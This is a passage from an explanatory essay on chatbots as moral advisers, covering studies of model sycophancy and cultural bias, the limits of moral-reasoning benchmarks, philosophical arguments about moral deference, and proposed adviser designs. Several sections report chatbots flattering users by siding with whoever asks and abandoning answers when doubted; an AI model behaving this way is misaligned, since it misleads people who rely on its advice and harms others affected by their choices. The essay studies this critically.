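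Newer chatbots still tend to agree with users. ChatGPT-5.5 usually agreed with them in the donation experiment, although a plan to give part of a prize to charity is easier to endorse than bad behaviour.

### Whose values does the advice assume?

A good adviser needs some idea of how other people will see an action. If a man in Morocco breaks his promise about the laptop, the harm depends partly on what his family thinks he owes his uncle. *Moral stereotyping in large language models* (*PNAS*, 2026) suggests that models often predict these views poorly. The account of its results here comes from Dolan (2026), *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*.

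The researchers had survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries about six kinds of moral concern, including care, loyalty and purity. They asked several models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, to predict how the average person in each country would answer. The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States and Canada, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Their estimates were furthest from the survey answers in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

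The researchers surveyed 4,666 more people in nine countries and put the questions to the models in local languages such as Arabic and Urdu, but the models still underestimated moral concern outside the West. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work that tested older models in 13 languages and found that their answers often didn't match the speakers' values. Language can also affect sycophancy. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes* cites work that found different levels of it in Arabic and English, so the same conflict might get a more flattering answer in one language than in the other.

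Mohammadi and colleagues got more encouraging results when they compared models' ratings of issues such as divorce and tax evasion with two international surveys. Ratings from many older or smaller models had almost no correlation with the survey answers, or a negative one, but GPT-4o's correlated much more strongly. This doesn't contradict the *PNAS* study, because a model can get a high correlation by rating some issues as more objectionable than others, as people almost everywhere do, and still underestimate how much Moroccans care about all of them.

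Both studies tested what models predict about people, not what the models advise. A chatbot could be wrong about the average Moroccan and still give one Moroccan good advice, especially if he explains what his family expects. The risk of bad advice is greater when he leaves this out and the chatbot makes Western assumptions instead.

### What good test results leave out

There is also good evidence in the models' favour. In blind comparisons, readers found GPT-4's advice about as useful as the Ethicist's. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that a well-known test has made models look worse than they are. For that test, philosophers listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. The written analyses of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 68% to 72% against these lists. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write such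 lists, the models' lists covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points.

The models' lists also contained many relevant points that the philosophers had missed. 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the test's rule that criteria should be general, and rewriting those criteria raised the models' scores by an average of 18 points.

So models seem able to identify most of what matters in a moral problem once someone has described it to them, but listing considerations may be easier than writing a sound analysis. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, produced lists that covered 81% of the philosophers' points, while its written analyses scored 54%. People who ask for advice get the analysis, and they need it to weigh those points soundly.

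Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) explain in *Beyond Verdicts* why a good score on most tests is little evidence of how well a model would advise people. They reviewed 69 papers that evaluate models' moral abilities. All but one had models give verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with some standard, such as the answers of online workers.

Their main complaint is that nearly all the test cases have the morally important facts already picked out, which they liken to doing 99% of the work for the model. The laptop dilemma includes the fact that the man made a promise. A real user might write only that someone has offered him $300 for a laptop his uncle wants for $200, and ask for help writing his uncle a polite message. A competent adviser would notice that something might be wrong and ask what he had told his uncle. Only three of the 69 papers tested whether a model could tell when it needed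 more information.

Matching human verdicts is also a doubtful goal when reasonable people disagree, and a majority's answers to different cases may be inconsistent. Snoswell and colleagues would instead ask whether a model's verdicts are reasonable, whether it treats similar cases alike, whether it can justify its verdicts and whether its mistakes are understandable.

A model can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. One that always recommended inaction would agree with the majority in every case where most people favour inaction. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a 2026 paper in *Nature*, distinguishes moral performance (producing appropriate answers) from moral competence (producing them because of the considerations that matter). The reasons a model writes down can't establish whether it has moral competence, because they may not be what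 produced the verdict. None of the papers that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed tested whether a model's stated reasons had produced its verdict.

Even the verdicts in these tests may be unstable. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' verdicts were sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgements don't hold up.

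### Which flaws can a reader catch?

Some flaws are visible to someone who reads one answer carefully and knows the situation. Others appear only when someone compares answers.

| Flaw | Where it shows | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense, or a mistake about the facts | One answer | Compare the answer with what happened |
| No question about an important missing fact | One answer | Think about what the chatbot wasn't told |
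| No mention of the other person's side | One answer | Look for it |
| Omission bias, or advice that depends on wording | Many answers | Ask the reverse question in a new conversation |
| Sycophancy | Many answers | Describe the same conflict as the other person would |
| Cultural slant | Many answers | Compare answers about many countries with surveys |
| Reasons that didn't produce the verdict | Many answers | Change the facts they mention and see whether the verdict changes |

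A reader may get a hint of sycophancy from a single answer, since Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to consider the other person's perspective. Someone who knows a culture well may also notice advice that doesn't fit it. But an answer can seem fair-minded by mentioning the uncle's feelings and still side with the man because he is the one asking.

The man could run two of these checks himself in a few minutes. He could start a new conversation and ask whether he should keep his promise, rather than whether he should sell to the new buyer. He could then start another and tell the story as his uncle would. If the answers conflict, he'll know that the advice depends on how he asks, though he still won't know which answer is right.

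Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" is a poor way to check its advice, because it may change its answer simply in response to the user's doubt. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a paper on relationship advice, cites research in which follow-ups like this made models change their answers 46% of the time and made them less accurate overall.

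## What is wrong with deferring to an AI on moral questions?

Someone who defers to an AI that is usually right may treat other people better without understanding why he should. Philosophers disagree about how much this lack of understanding matters. Those who defend moral deference have in mind an adviser whom a person has reason to think reliable. In experiments, however, people followed an AI's advice about as much when its earlier answers had been nonsense as when they had not.

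Most of the philosophical arguments are about deferring to other people, on the assumption that the adviser knows the right answer. That assumption is less plausible for a chatbot, whose verdict can change with the wording of the question, but it helps to show whether anything is wrong with deferring apart from the risk of bad advice.

### Google Maps and Google Morals

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagined an app that answers moral questions the way Google Maps gives directions. Few people see anything wrong with relying on a phone to get around New York. It seems worse to ask an app whether animal suffering outweighs the pleasure of a steak and adopt its answer, even if the answer is right. Philosophers call this difference the asymmetry of deference. Landes and colleagues cite experiments in which ordinary participants also saw a problem with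 relying entirely on other people's moral advice.

Howell sees little wrong with deferring about the facts behind a moral question, such as whether an animal can suffer. He is more troubled when people ask an adviser to apply values they already hold, and most troubled when they take the values themselves from the adviser. If the man with the laptop asks a chatbot whether a spoken promise is legally binding, he is asking only for a fact. If he says family matters more to him than money and asks what he should do, he is asking the chatbot to apply his own values. If he asks whether promises matter at all, he is asking it for a value.

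Moral deference may seem wrong partly because it's hard to tell who is reliable, but that can't fully explain the unease. To check an app's record on moral questions, a person must already know some of the right answers, and judging reliability is a serious difficulty with real chatbots. Howell replies that he could check the app on questions he is sure about and then trust it on harder ones, and that people routinely trust scientists whose work they can't check. More importantly, using Google Morals still seems wrong when we imagine *knowing* that it is reliable.

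### Knowing what to do but not why

The philosopher Alison Hills gives the best-known explanation of what is wrong with moral deference, which is that it provides moral knowledge without moral understanding. In a 2009 paper quoted in Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012), she describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat but realises that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them further, Eleanor believes a reliable friend who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Hills thinks that adults who can think about moral questions have strong reasons to do so, and that refusing is unacceptable.

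Hills defines understanding by six abilities, which Howell sets out. The table applies them to the laptop.

| Someone who understands why an act is right can… | For example, the man can… |
|---|---|
| follow another person's explanation | see his sister's point when she says their uncle was counting on him |
| explain it in his own words | tell the new buyer why the laptop is no longer for sale |
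| get from the reason to the conclusion | learn that his uncle passed up another laptop, and conclude that he should keep his promise |
| do the same in a similar case | learn that a neighbour cancelled a taxi because he offered her a lift, and conclude that he should drive her |
| get from the conclusion to the reason | say what is wrong with selling to the new buyer |
| do the same in a similar case | say what would be wrong with leaving the neighbour stranded |

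If he has only the chatbot's verdict, he may not be able to do any of these things. He'll keep this promise, but he may not see that the lift raises the same issue. Hills also connects understanding with virtue. According to *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, she thinks a virtuous person is "her own moral compass" and doesn't merely have access to one.

A philosophy blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), accepts that taking someone's word gives a person knowledge at best, not understanding, but argues that this makes deferring less than ideal rather than bad. Ignoring good advice doesn't produce understanding either, and someone who refuses to ask and gets the answer wrong lacks knowledge too. Deferring can also be a first step towards understanding. Howell points out that everyone starts by taking moral beliefs from their elders, and that what matters is whether they later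 learn the reasons.

Hills doesn't think this is the only possible explanation. In *Moral Testimony* (2013), she also discusses whether moral knowledge exists, whether one person can pass it to another, and whether trusting others' moral views damages a person's character.

### What deference does to character

Howell uses two invented people to argue that character matters more than understanding. Urkel has mastered ethical theory and can explain any verdict, but he has no moral feelings, so he has to look up whether causing needless pain is bad. Ursula reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it, but she can't explain why and struggles to follow other people's explanations. Urkel has Hills's abilities and Ursula lacks four of them, yet Ursula seems the better person.

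Howell worries that a belief taken from an app comes without the feelings and motives that normally go with it. A generous person gives, wants to give and is glad to have given, and each of these strengthens the others. But someone who hears from an expert that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera may believe it without wanting to listen to it. Similarly, the man may accept that he should keep his promise but resent his uncle for it all week. If so, the belief may do little to make him keep his next promise.

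Howell's conclusion is milder than his example suggests. He faults the person who needs to defer, not the act of deferring, and he thinks people should often defer when they would otherwise do wrong. Crisp makes a similar concession in *Moral testimony pessimism*. He argues that relying on others' moral judgement conflicts with true practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for. But he calls this a *pro tanto* fault, meaning that it always counts against deferring, though other considerations can outweigh it.

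*Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* (Fileva 2022) raises a good objection to all of these explanations. People often trust their gut feelings without understanding them, as they do about the trolley problem, and they often make sound moral judgements without feeling much. A fully wise person would have both the understanding and the feeling. Yet we don't usually think it's inappropriate for people to rely on just one, as long as it is their own. We seem to be bothered when they rely on someone else's understanding or feeling instead.

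### A shared search for moral truth

Fileva suggests that moral deference is a problem because Western societies treat morality as shared work, much like democratic government, in which every competent adult has a duty to take part. In her view, if someone finds a conclusion hard to accept, that is some evidence that it is wrong, and the community loses this evidence if that person adopts someone else's view instead. We expect to find the truth sooner in physics if we leave the work to specialists, but Fileva thinks we do better in morality by consulting everyone, because even the wisest person can't take every perspective into account and a supposed authority may turn out to be selfish.

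She therefore treats moral deference as "guilty until proven innocent". A diner can let a friend work out the tip just because it's convenient, but he needs a better reason to let the friend decide a moral question for him, and high stakes can be one.

This argument doesn't apply equally everywhere. Fileva acknowledges that some religious and traditional communities expect people to follow scripture, clergy or elders. Someone in such a community might object to a chatbot only because it is the wrong authority. But Fileva has doubts about a society that pressures adults to defer. She quotes the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, who realises after decades of trusting his employer's judgement that he can't even say he made his own mistakes.

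Fileva thinks the shared search for moral truth suffers when many people habitually defer to AI. One man who asks a chatbot about one laptop does almost no harm to that search.

### The uncle bears the risk

Defenders of deference point out that moral mistakes usually hurt other people. In *Moral Deference*, the philosopher David Enoch argues that, other things being equal, we have a duty to minimise the risk of doing wrong. When someone else is more likely to be right than we are, that duty can require us to defer to them.

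Suppose the man would be right about dilemmas like this one 70% of the time, and his adviser 80% of the time. He would then do wrong in 30 cases out of 100 if he decided for himself, and in 20 if he deferred. The ten extra wrongs would harm people like his uncle.

The adviser is more likely to be right even when the two disagree, so he would still do worse if he deferred only when he couldn't find fault with the advice. Suppose there are two options, and he and the adviser make mistakes independently. The adviser alone is right in 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of cases, and he alone is right in 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%. The adviser is therefore right in 24 of every 38 disagreements, or 63%.

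Sliwa starts from ordinary cases in which nobody objects to taking advice. An engaged couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more for the wedding. A girl can't tell whether her friends are teasing a new classmate or bullying her. Each asks someone whose judgement they trust. Sliwa argues that the adviser may see more clearly because they have no stake in the answer, and may also be better at making the relevant distinction, just as an experienced doctor can see signs of disease in an X-ray that a trainee misses.

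Hills says such cases differ from deference because people who take advice properly use it to guide their own thinking. Sliwa replies that people should sometimes avoid thinking further. If the girl thinks again, she may find new excuses for her friends, or overcorrect and treat a harmless joke as bullying. A man who stands to gain $100 has a similar reason to distrust his second thoughts.

Sliwa thinks the cases that make moral deference look bad involve some fault other than the deference itself. In one, a man calls a friend to ask whether he should ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child. It is appalling that he doesn't know, but given that he doesn't, it's good that he asks. In another case, Eleanor's mistake is to settle a controversial question by asking one friend, when another equally sensible friend might have told her the opposite. Someone who asks her mother about every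 hard decision so that she can blame her later isn't looking for the right answer.

Fileva objects that this leaves few cases where deference is useful. If the answer is obvious, something is wrong with the person asking, and if it's controversial, she can't tell which adviser is right. But the wedding and bullying cases fall between these extremes, as many everyday dilemmas probably do.

Enoch agrees that moral deference still seems "fishy". He explains this by saying that we want people to respond emotionally to what makes an act wrong, and not only to the fact that it is wrong. We'd like the man to care that his uncle will be let down. Sreenivasen (2023), another defender of moral deference, argues that deferring to people who exemplify a virtue is in several respects easier to defend than moral deference in general.

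### People seem to defer for the wrong reasons

Some defences of deference don't justify what people do with chatbots. Sliwa's couple and Enoch's ideal deferrer follow someone because that person is more likely to be right. The people who followed AdviceAI after it gave nonsense answers had no such reason.

People do check advice to some extent, since absurd reasons put them off. Sliwa thinks we should check even a reliable source this way. If a trusted doctor recommends cyanide for a headache, the patient should think again. But this check is meant to catch occasional mistakes by someone already known to be reliable, and it can't make an unreliable adviser reliable.

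Sliwa's two reasons for taking advice also apply unevenly to chatbots. A chatbot may well notice considerations that the man has missed. It also doesn't stand to gain the $100, so it should be a good check on his self-interest, but a sycophantic chatbot tends to agree with him anyway. The calculation about disagreements then fails, because it depends on the adviser's mistakes being independent of his. A chatbot that always agreed with him would be right only as often as he is, 70% of the time, and he'd feel more confident when he was wrong.

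In *Symposium II*, a debate with Crisp, Lillehammer argued that whether relying on moral testimony is legitimate depends partly on contingent facts, including whom to trust. That seems right for AI. Whether deferring to a chatbot is reckless or responsible depends on how reliable it is on the question at hand, and most users have little idea how reliable it is.

### Loss of moral skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor warns of "moral deskilling", in which people become worse at moral judgement because they stop practising it. *Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, Moore and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, raises this worry about AI advisers. If an adviser does the deliberating, its user may only ever decide whether to accept the result.

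Advice can also build skill. Sliwa's trainee learns to read X-rays by asking her supervisor about the hard ones, and someone who often sounds rude without meaning to can learn from a friend who reads his emails before he sends them. Whether advice builds skill probably depends on what people do before and after they ask. A trainee gets useful feedback if she makes her own diagnosis and then compares it with her supervisor's, but she learns very little if she just passes the X-ray on.

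Moral questions are harder to learn from in this way. A doctor may later find out whether the patient had the disease, but the man has no comparable way to find out whether he was right to keep his promise. If he practises against a chatbot's answers, he'll get better at predicting the chatbot, which is a moral skill only to the extent that the chatbot is right.

How often people ask also matters. Someone who consults a chatbot about one moral question a month still makes many small decisions alone, such as whether to interrupt a colleague or admit a mistake. The worry is more serious for people who ask every day, or for children who start asking before they have developed much moral skill.

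Asking a chatbot may also replace a conversation with a friend. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* points out that people who ask for moral advice often want closeness more than instruction, and that confiding in someone is a good way to grow closer. A friend may also challenge the person asking. The article recommends asking a friend as well as the chatbot, which would avoid most of this loss.

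### Does it matter that an LLM doesn't care about the truth?

Some philosophers think LLMs are especially unsuitable to defer to because they produce likely sequences of words without regard for whether they are true. Landes and colleagues cite Hicks, Humphries and Slater's 2024 paper *ChatGPT is bullshit*, which uses "bullshit" in the philosophical sense of speech that is indifferent to truth. On this view, even correct advice from an LLM lacks the commitment that makes a friend's advice worth taking.

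A source can be accurate without caring about the truth. People rightly rely on thermometers, for example. If an LLM's moral advice were usually right, its lack of concern for the truth wouldn't make the advice any riskier to follow. Concern for the truth matters more when nobody can check the results. A friend who wants to get the answer right will say when she doesn't know enough to advise, and will correct herself if she later changes her mind.

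In a different reply, Landes and colleagues suggest that good reasons are still good when they come from a bad source. If a chatbot points out that the uncle passed up another laptop, the man can confirm this and see for himself why it matters. He is then relying on his own judgement, so it doesn't matter whether the chatbot cares about the truth.

The reply is sound, but it applies only to people who weigh the reasons. In the experiments, adding reasons to a recommendation gave it little extra influence. Even a careful reader can go wrong if the chatbot gives good reasons for only one side. The new buyer is offering a fair price and the man could use the extra $100, but someone who reads only those two points may be misled without believing anything false.

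### When everyone asks the same adviser

A moral adviser can make every user more accurate and still make the community less accurate. Suppose 101 people answer questions that each have one right and one wrong answer, and each person is right 70% of the time. If they judge independently, the majority will be wrong on only about one question in 77,000, because it's very unlikely that at least 51 of them will make the same mistake by chance. If they all follow one adviser who is right 80% of the time, each person does better, but they all make the same mistakes, so the majority is wrong on one question in five.

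In reality, only some people would defer. The table assumes that each person has a fixed chance of following the adviser and otherwise judges independently.

| Chance that a person follows the adviser | Average share who are right when the adviser is wrong | How often the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 63% | 0.07% |
| 20% | 56% | 2% |
| 30% | 49% | 12% |
| 50% | 35% | 20% |
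| 100% | 0% | 20% |

The danger of deferring rises sharply once a little under 30% of people do it. At that point, only about half the community is right when the adviser is wrong, so the majority no longer corrects the adviser's mistakes.

The experiments suggest that deference is below that level for everyday dilemmas. Groups given opposite advice usually ended up 10 to 20 percentage points apart, so wrong advice might lower the share of people who are right by 5 to 10 points. Shared advice is most dangerous on closely divided questions. If 70% of people would have been right without the advice, the majority would nearly always still be right, but if only 55% would have been, a 10-point drop would usually make the majority wrong.

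This model also makes independent judgement look better than it is. Real people don't judge independently, because they share schools, newspapers and religions. They may also be wrong more often than right on some questions, for instance when most of a society shares a prejudice. If each of the 101 people were right only 45% of the time, their majority would be right only about 16% of the time, and an adviser who was right 80% of the time would do much better.

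Most personal dilemmas aren't settled by majority vote. If 100 people each decide whether to keep a promise, the number who choose wrongly is what matters, so 20 mistakes are better than 30, even if all 20 come from the same AI's advice. Shared error matters more when a community makes laws, sets norms or relies on dissent to notice its mistakes. If 30 people in 100 are wrong, the other 70 can object, but nobody will object if all 100 have followed the same bad advice.

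Real chatbots don't behave like a single adviser, since their answers can depend on how the question is worded and who is asking. Random inconsistency makes users' errors less alike, while a consistent lean, such as the preference for inaction that several models share, makes them more alike. Sycophancy could lead a chatbot to tell the man and his uncle each that he is in the right, so that they make the same kind of mistake but disagree more than before.

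### Advisers that apply the user's own values

In 2018, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an artificial moral adviser that would work out what users should do according to their own values. As Liu and colleagues describe the design, users would state their moral commitments, and the system would gather relevant information and recommend an action. It would be free of emotion, favour nobody unless told to, and give the same answer whenever the values and circumstances were the same. Moral experts would set some limits, such as a ban on advising users to kill or steal.

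In Howell's terms, this is one of the less troubling kinds of deference, because the verdict comes from values the user already holds. A consistent adviser would also give the same answer however the question was worded. Users with different values would get different advice, which would make shared mistakes less likely, although any fault in the limits or in how the system weighs values would still affect everyone.

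Liu and colleagues doubt that people have stable values to enter. The man might rank loyalty to family far above money on Sunday and think differently on Monday, when his landlord raises the rent. They argue that people are never free of bias and able to state their "true" values. The fixed limits could also cause trouble. A rule against all violence would stop the adviser from recommending that someone tackle an armed attacker, and a rule against racial discrimination could conflict with a user's wish to support minority-owned businesses.

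Giubilini and Savulescu hope that such advice would also make people reflect. For example, an AI might tell someone who wants to be more altruistic to donate most of her disposable income, and she might then reconsider either her spending or her principles. The evidence on how people respond to an AI's reasons makes this seem less likely, because if people respond mainly to the recommendation, they may follow or reject it without thinking about the values behind it.

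Park and colleagues' experiment with three chatbots came close to testing this design. When the recommendation was the same, participants showed no clear preference for reasons that matched their values. The experiment didn't measure persuasion, but it raises the possibility that users wouldn't care much about the feature that is supposed to make this adviser acceptable.

### Advisers that ask questions

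Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers think Giubilini and Savulescu's design leaves the user too passive. In 2020 they proposed a Socratic assistant instead, meant to improve people's moral thinking through dialogue. It might ask the man what his uncle has done since the promise, or whether he'd accept the same excuse from someone who had promised him something.

Liu and colleagues partly agree with the criticism but point out that users can also reject an adviser's recommendations, ignore them or get a second opinion. The experiments suggest that people use this freedom less than they think, since many who moved towards the advice believed it hadn't affected them.

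A Socratic assistant that really gives no recommendation avoids the main problem, because there is nothing to defer to, but for the same reason it may change few minds. It also loses the benefit that matters to Enoch. If the man answers every question thoughtfully and still decides to sell to the new buyer, his uncle is no better off. Questions can also steer people. If an assistant asks only about the uncle's feelings, it is making an unstated recommendation.

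The conversational experiments described earlier only partly test the Socratic assistant, because ChatGPT usually suggested an amount in the donation study and Lyu and colleagues' chatbots argued from one moral theory. The Socratic assistant is meant to improve people's moral reasoning, and neither study measured that.

### Advisers without authority

*Rage against the authority machines*, a 2025 paper by Ethan Landes, Cristina Voinea and Radu Uszkai, discusses how to design AI advisers for moral improvement. It draws on the problem of authority to argue that an adviser should encourage users to change their minds because of the reasons, not because the adviser said so.

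People can apparently defer to an adviser without regarding it as an authority. AdviceAI had very little authority after its nonsense answers, but its advice still influenced people. Making an adviser seem less authoritative, for example by having it admit that it is often wrong, may therefore not reduce deference.

Delaying the recommendation, or leaving it out, would probably help more. An AI adviser could ask for the user's own answer first, then give the best reasons on each side, and offer a recommendation only if the user still wants one. That would at least encourage people to think about the question before they had an answer to defer to, though some would no doubt skip straight to the recommendation.

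Liu and colleagues favour a more limited adviser for a specific field. Landes and colleagues mention medicine as an example, because it has some widely agreed ethical guidelines. Such an adviser would be of no use to the man with the laptop, but it fits Sliwa's point about controversy, since deferring makes more sense when the experts agree.

### Which harms have researchers measured?

The experiments and model tests in earlier sections measured some of these harms directly. The case for the others rests mostly on philosophical argument or on comparisons with other skills.

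| Possible harm | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People treat others worse | Measured in particular cases: endorsement made people less willing to repair a conflict than criticism did, and advice to lie made people lie more |
| People don't notice the influence | Measured in the trolley problem |
| People accept verdicts without weighing reasons | Measured indirectly, by removing the reasons or making them absurd |
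| Many users make the same mistake | Partly measured: several models share the same biases, but the effect on public opinion is a matter of argument |
| People lose moral skill | Argued for, by analogy with other skills that need practice |
| People understand less or have worse characters | Argued for |

An experiment could measure parts of the last two harms, such as whether people who use a moral adviser for several months become worse at judging new cases on their own. It couldn't settle the disagreement between Hills and Sliwa, because they could agree on how much understanding the man loses by deferring and how much more likely he is to treat his uncle well, and still disagree about whether he should have asked for advice.
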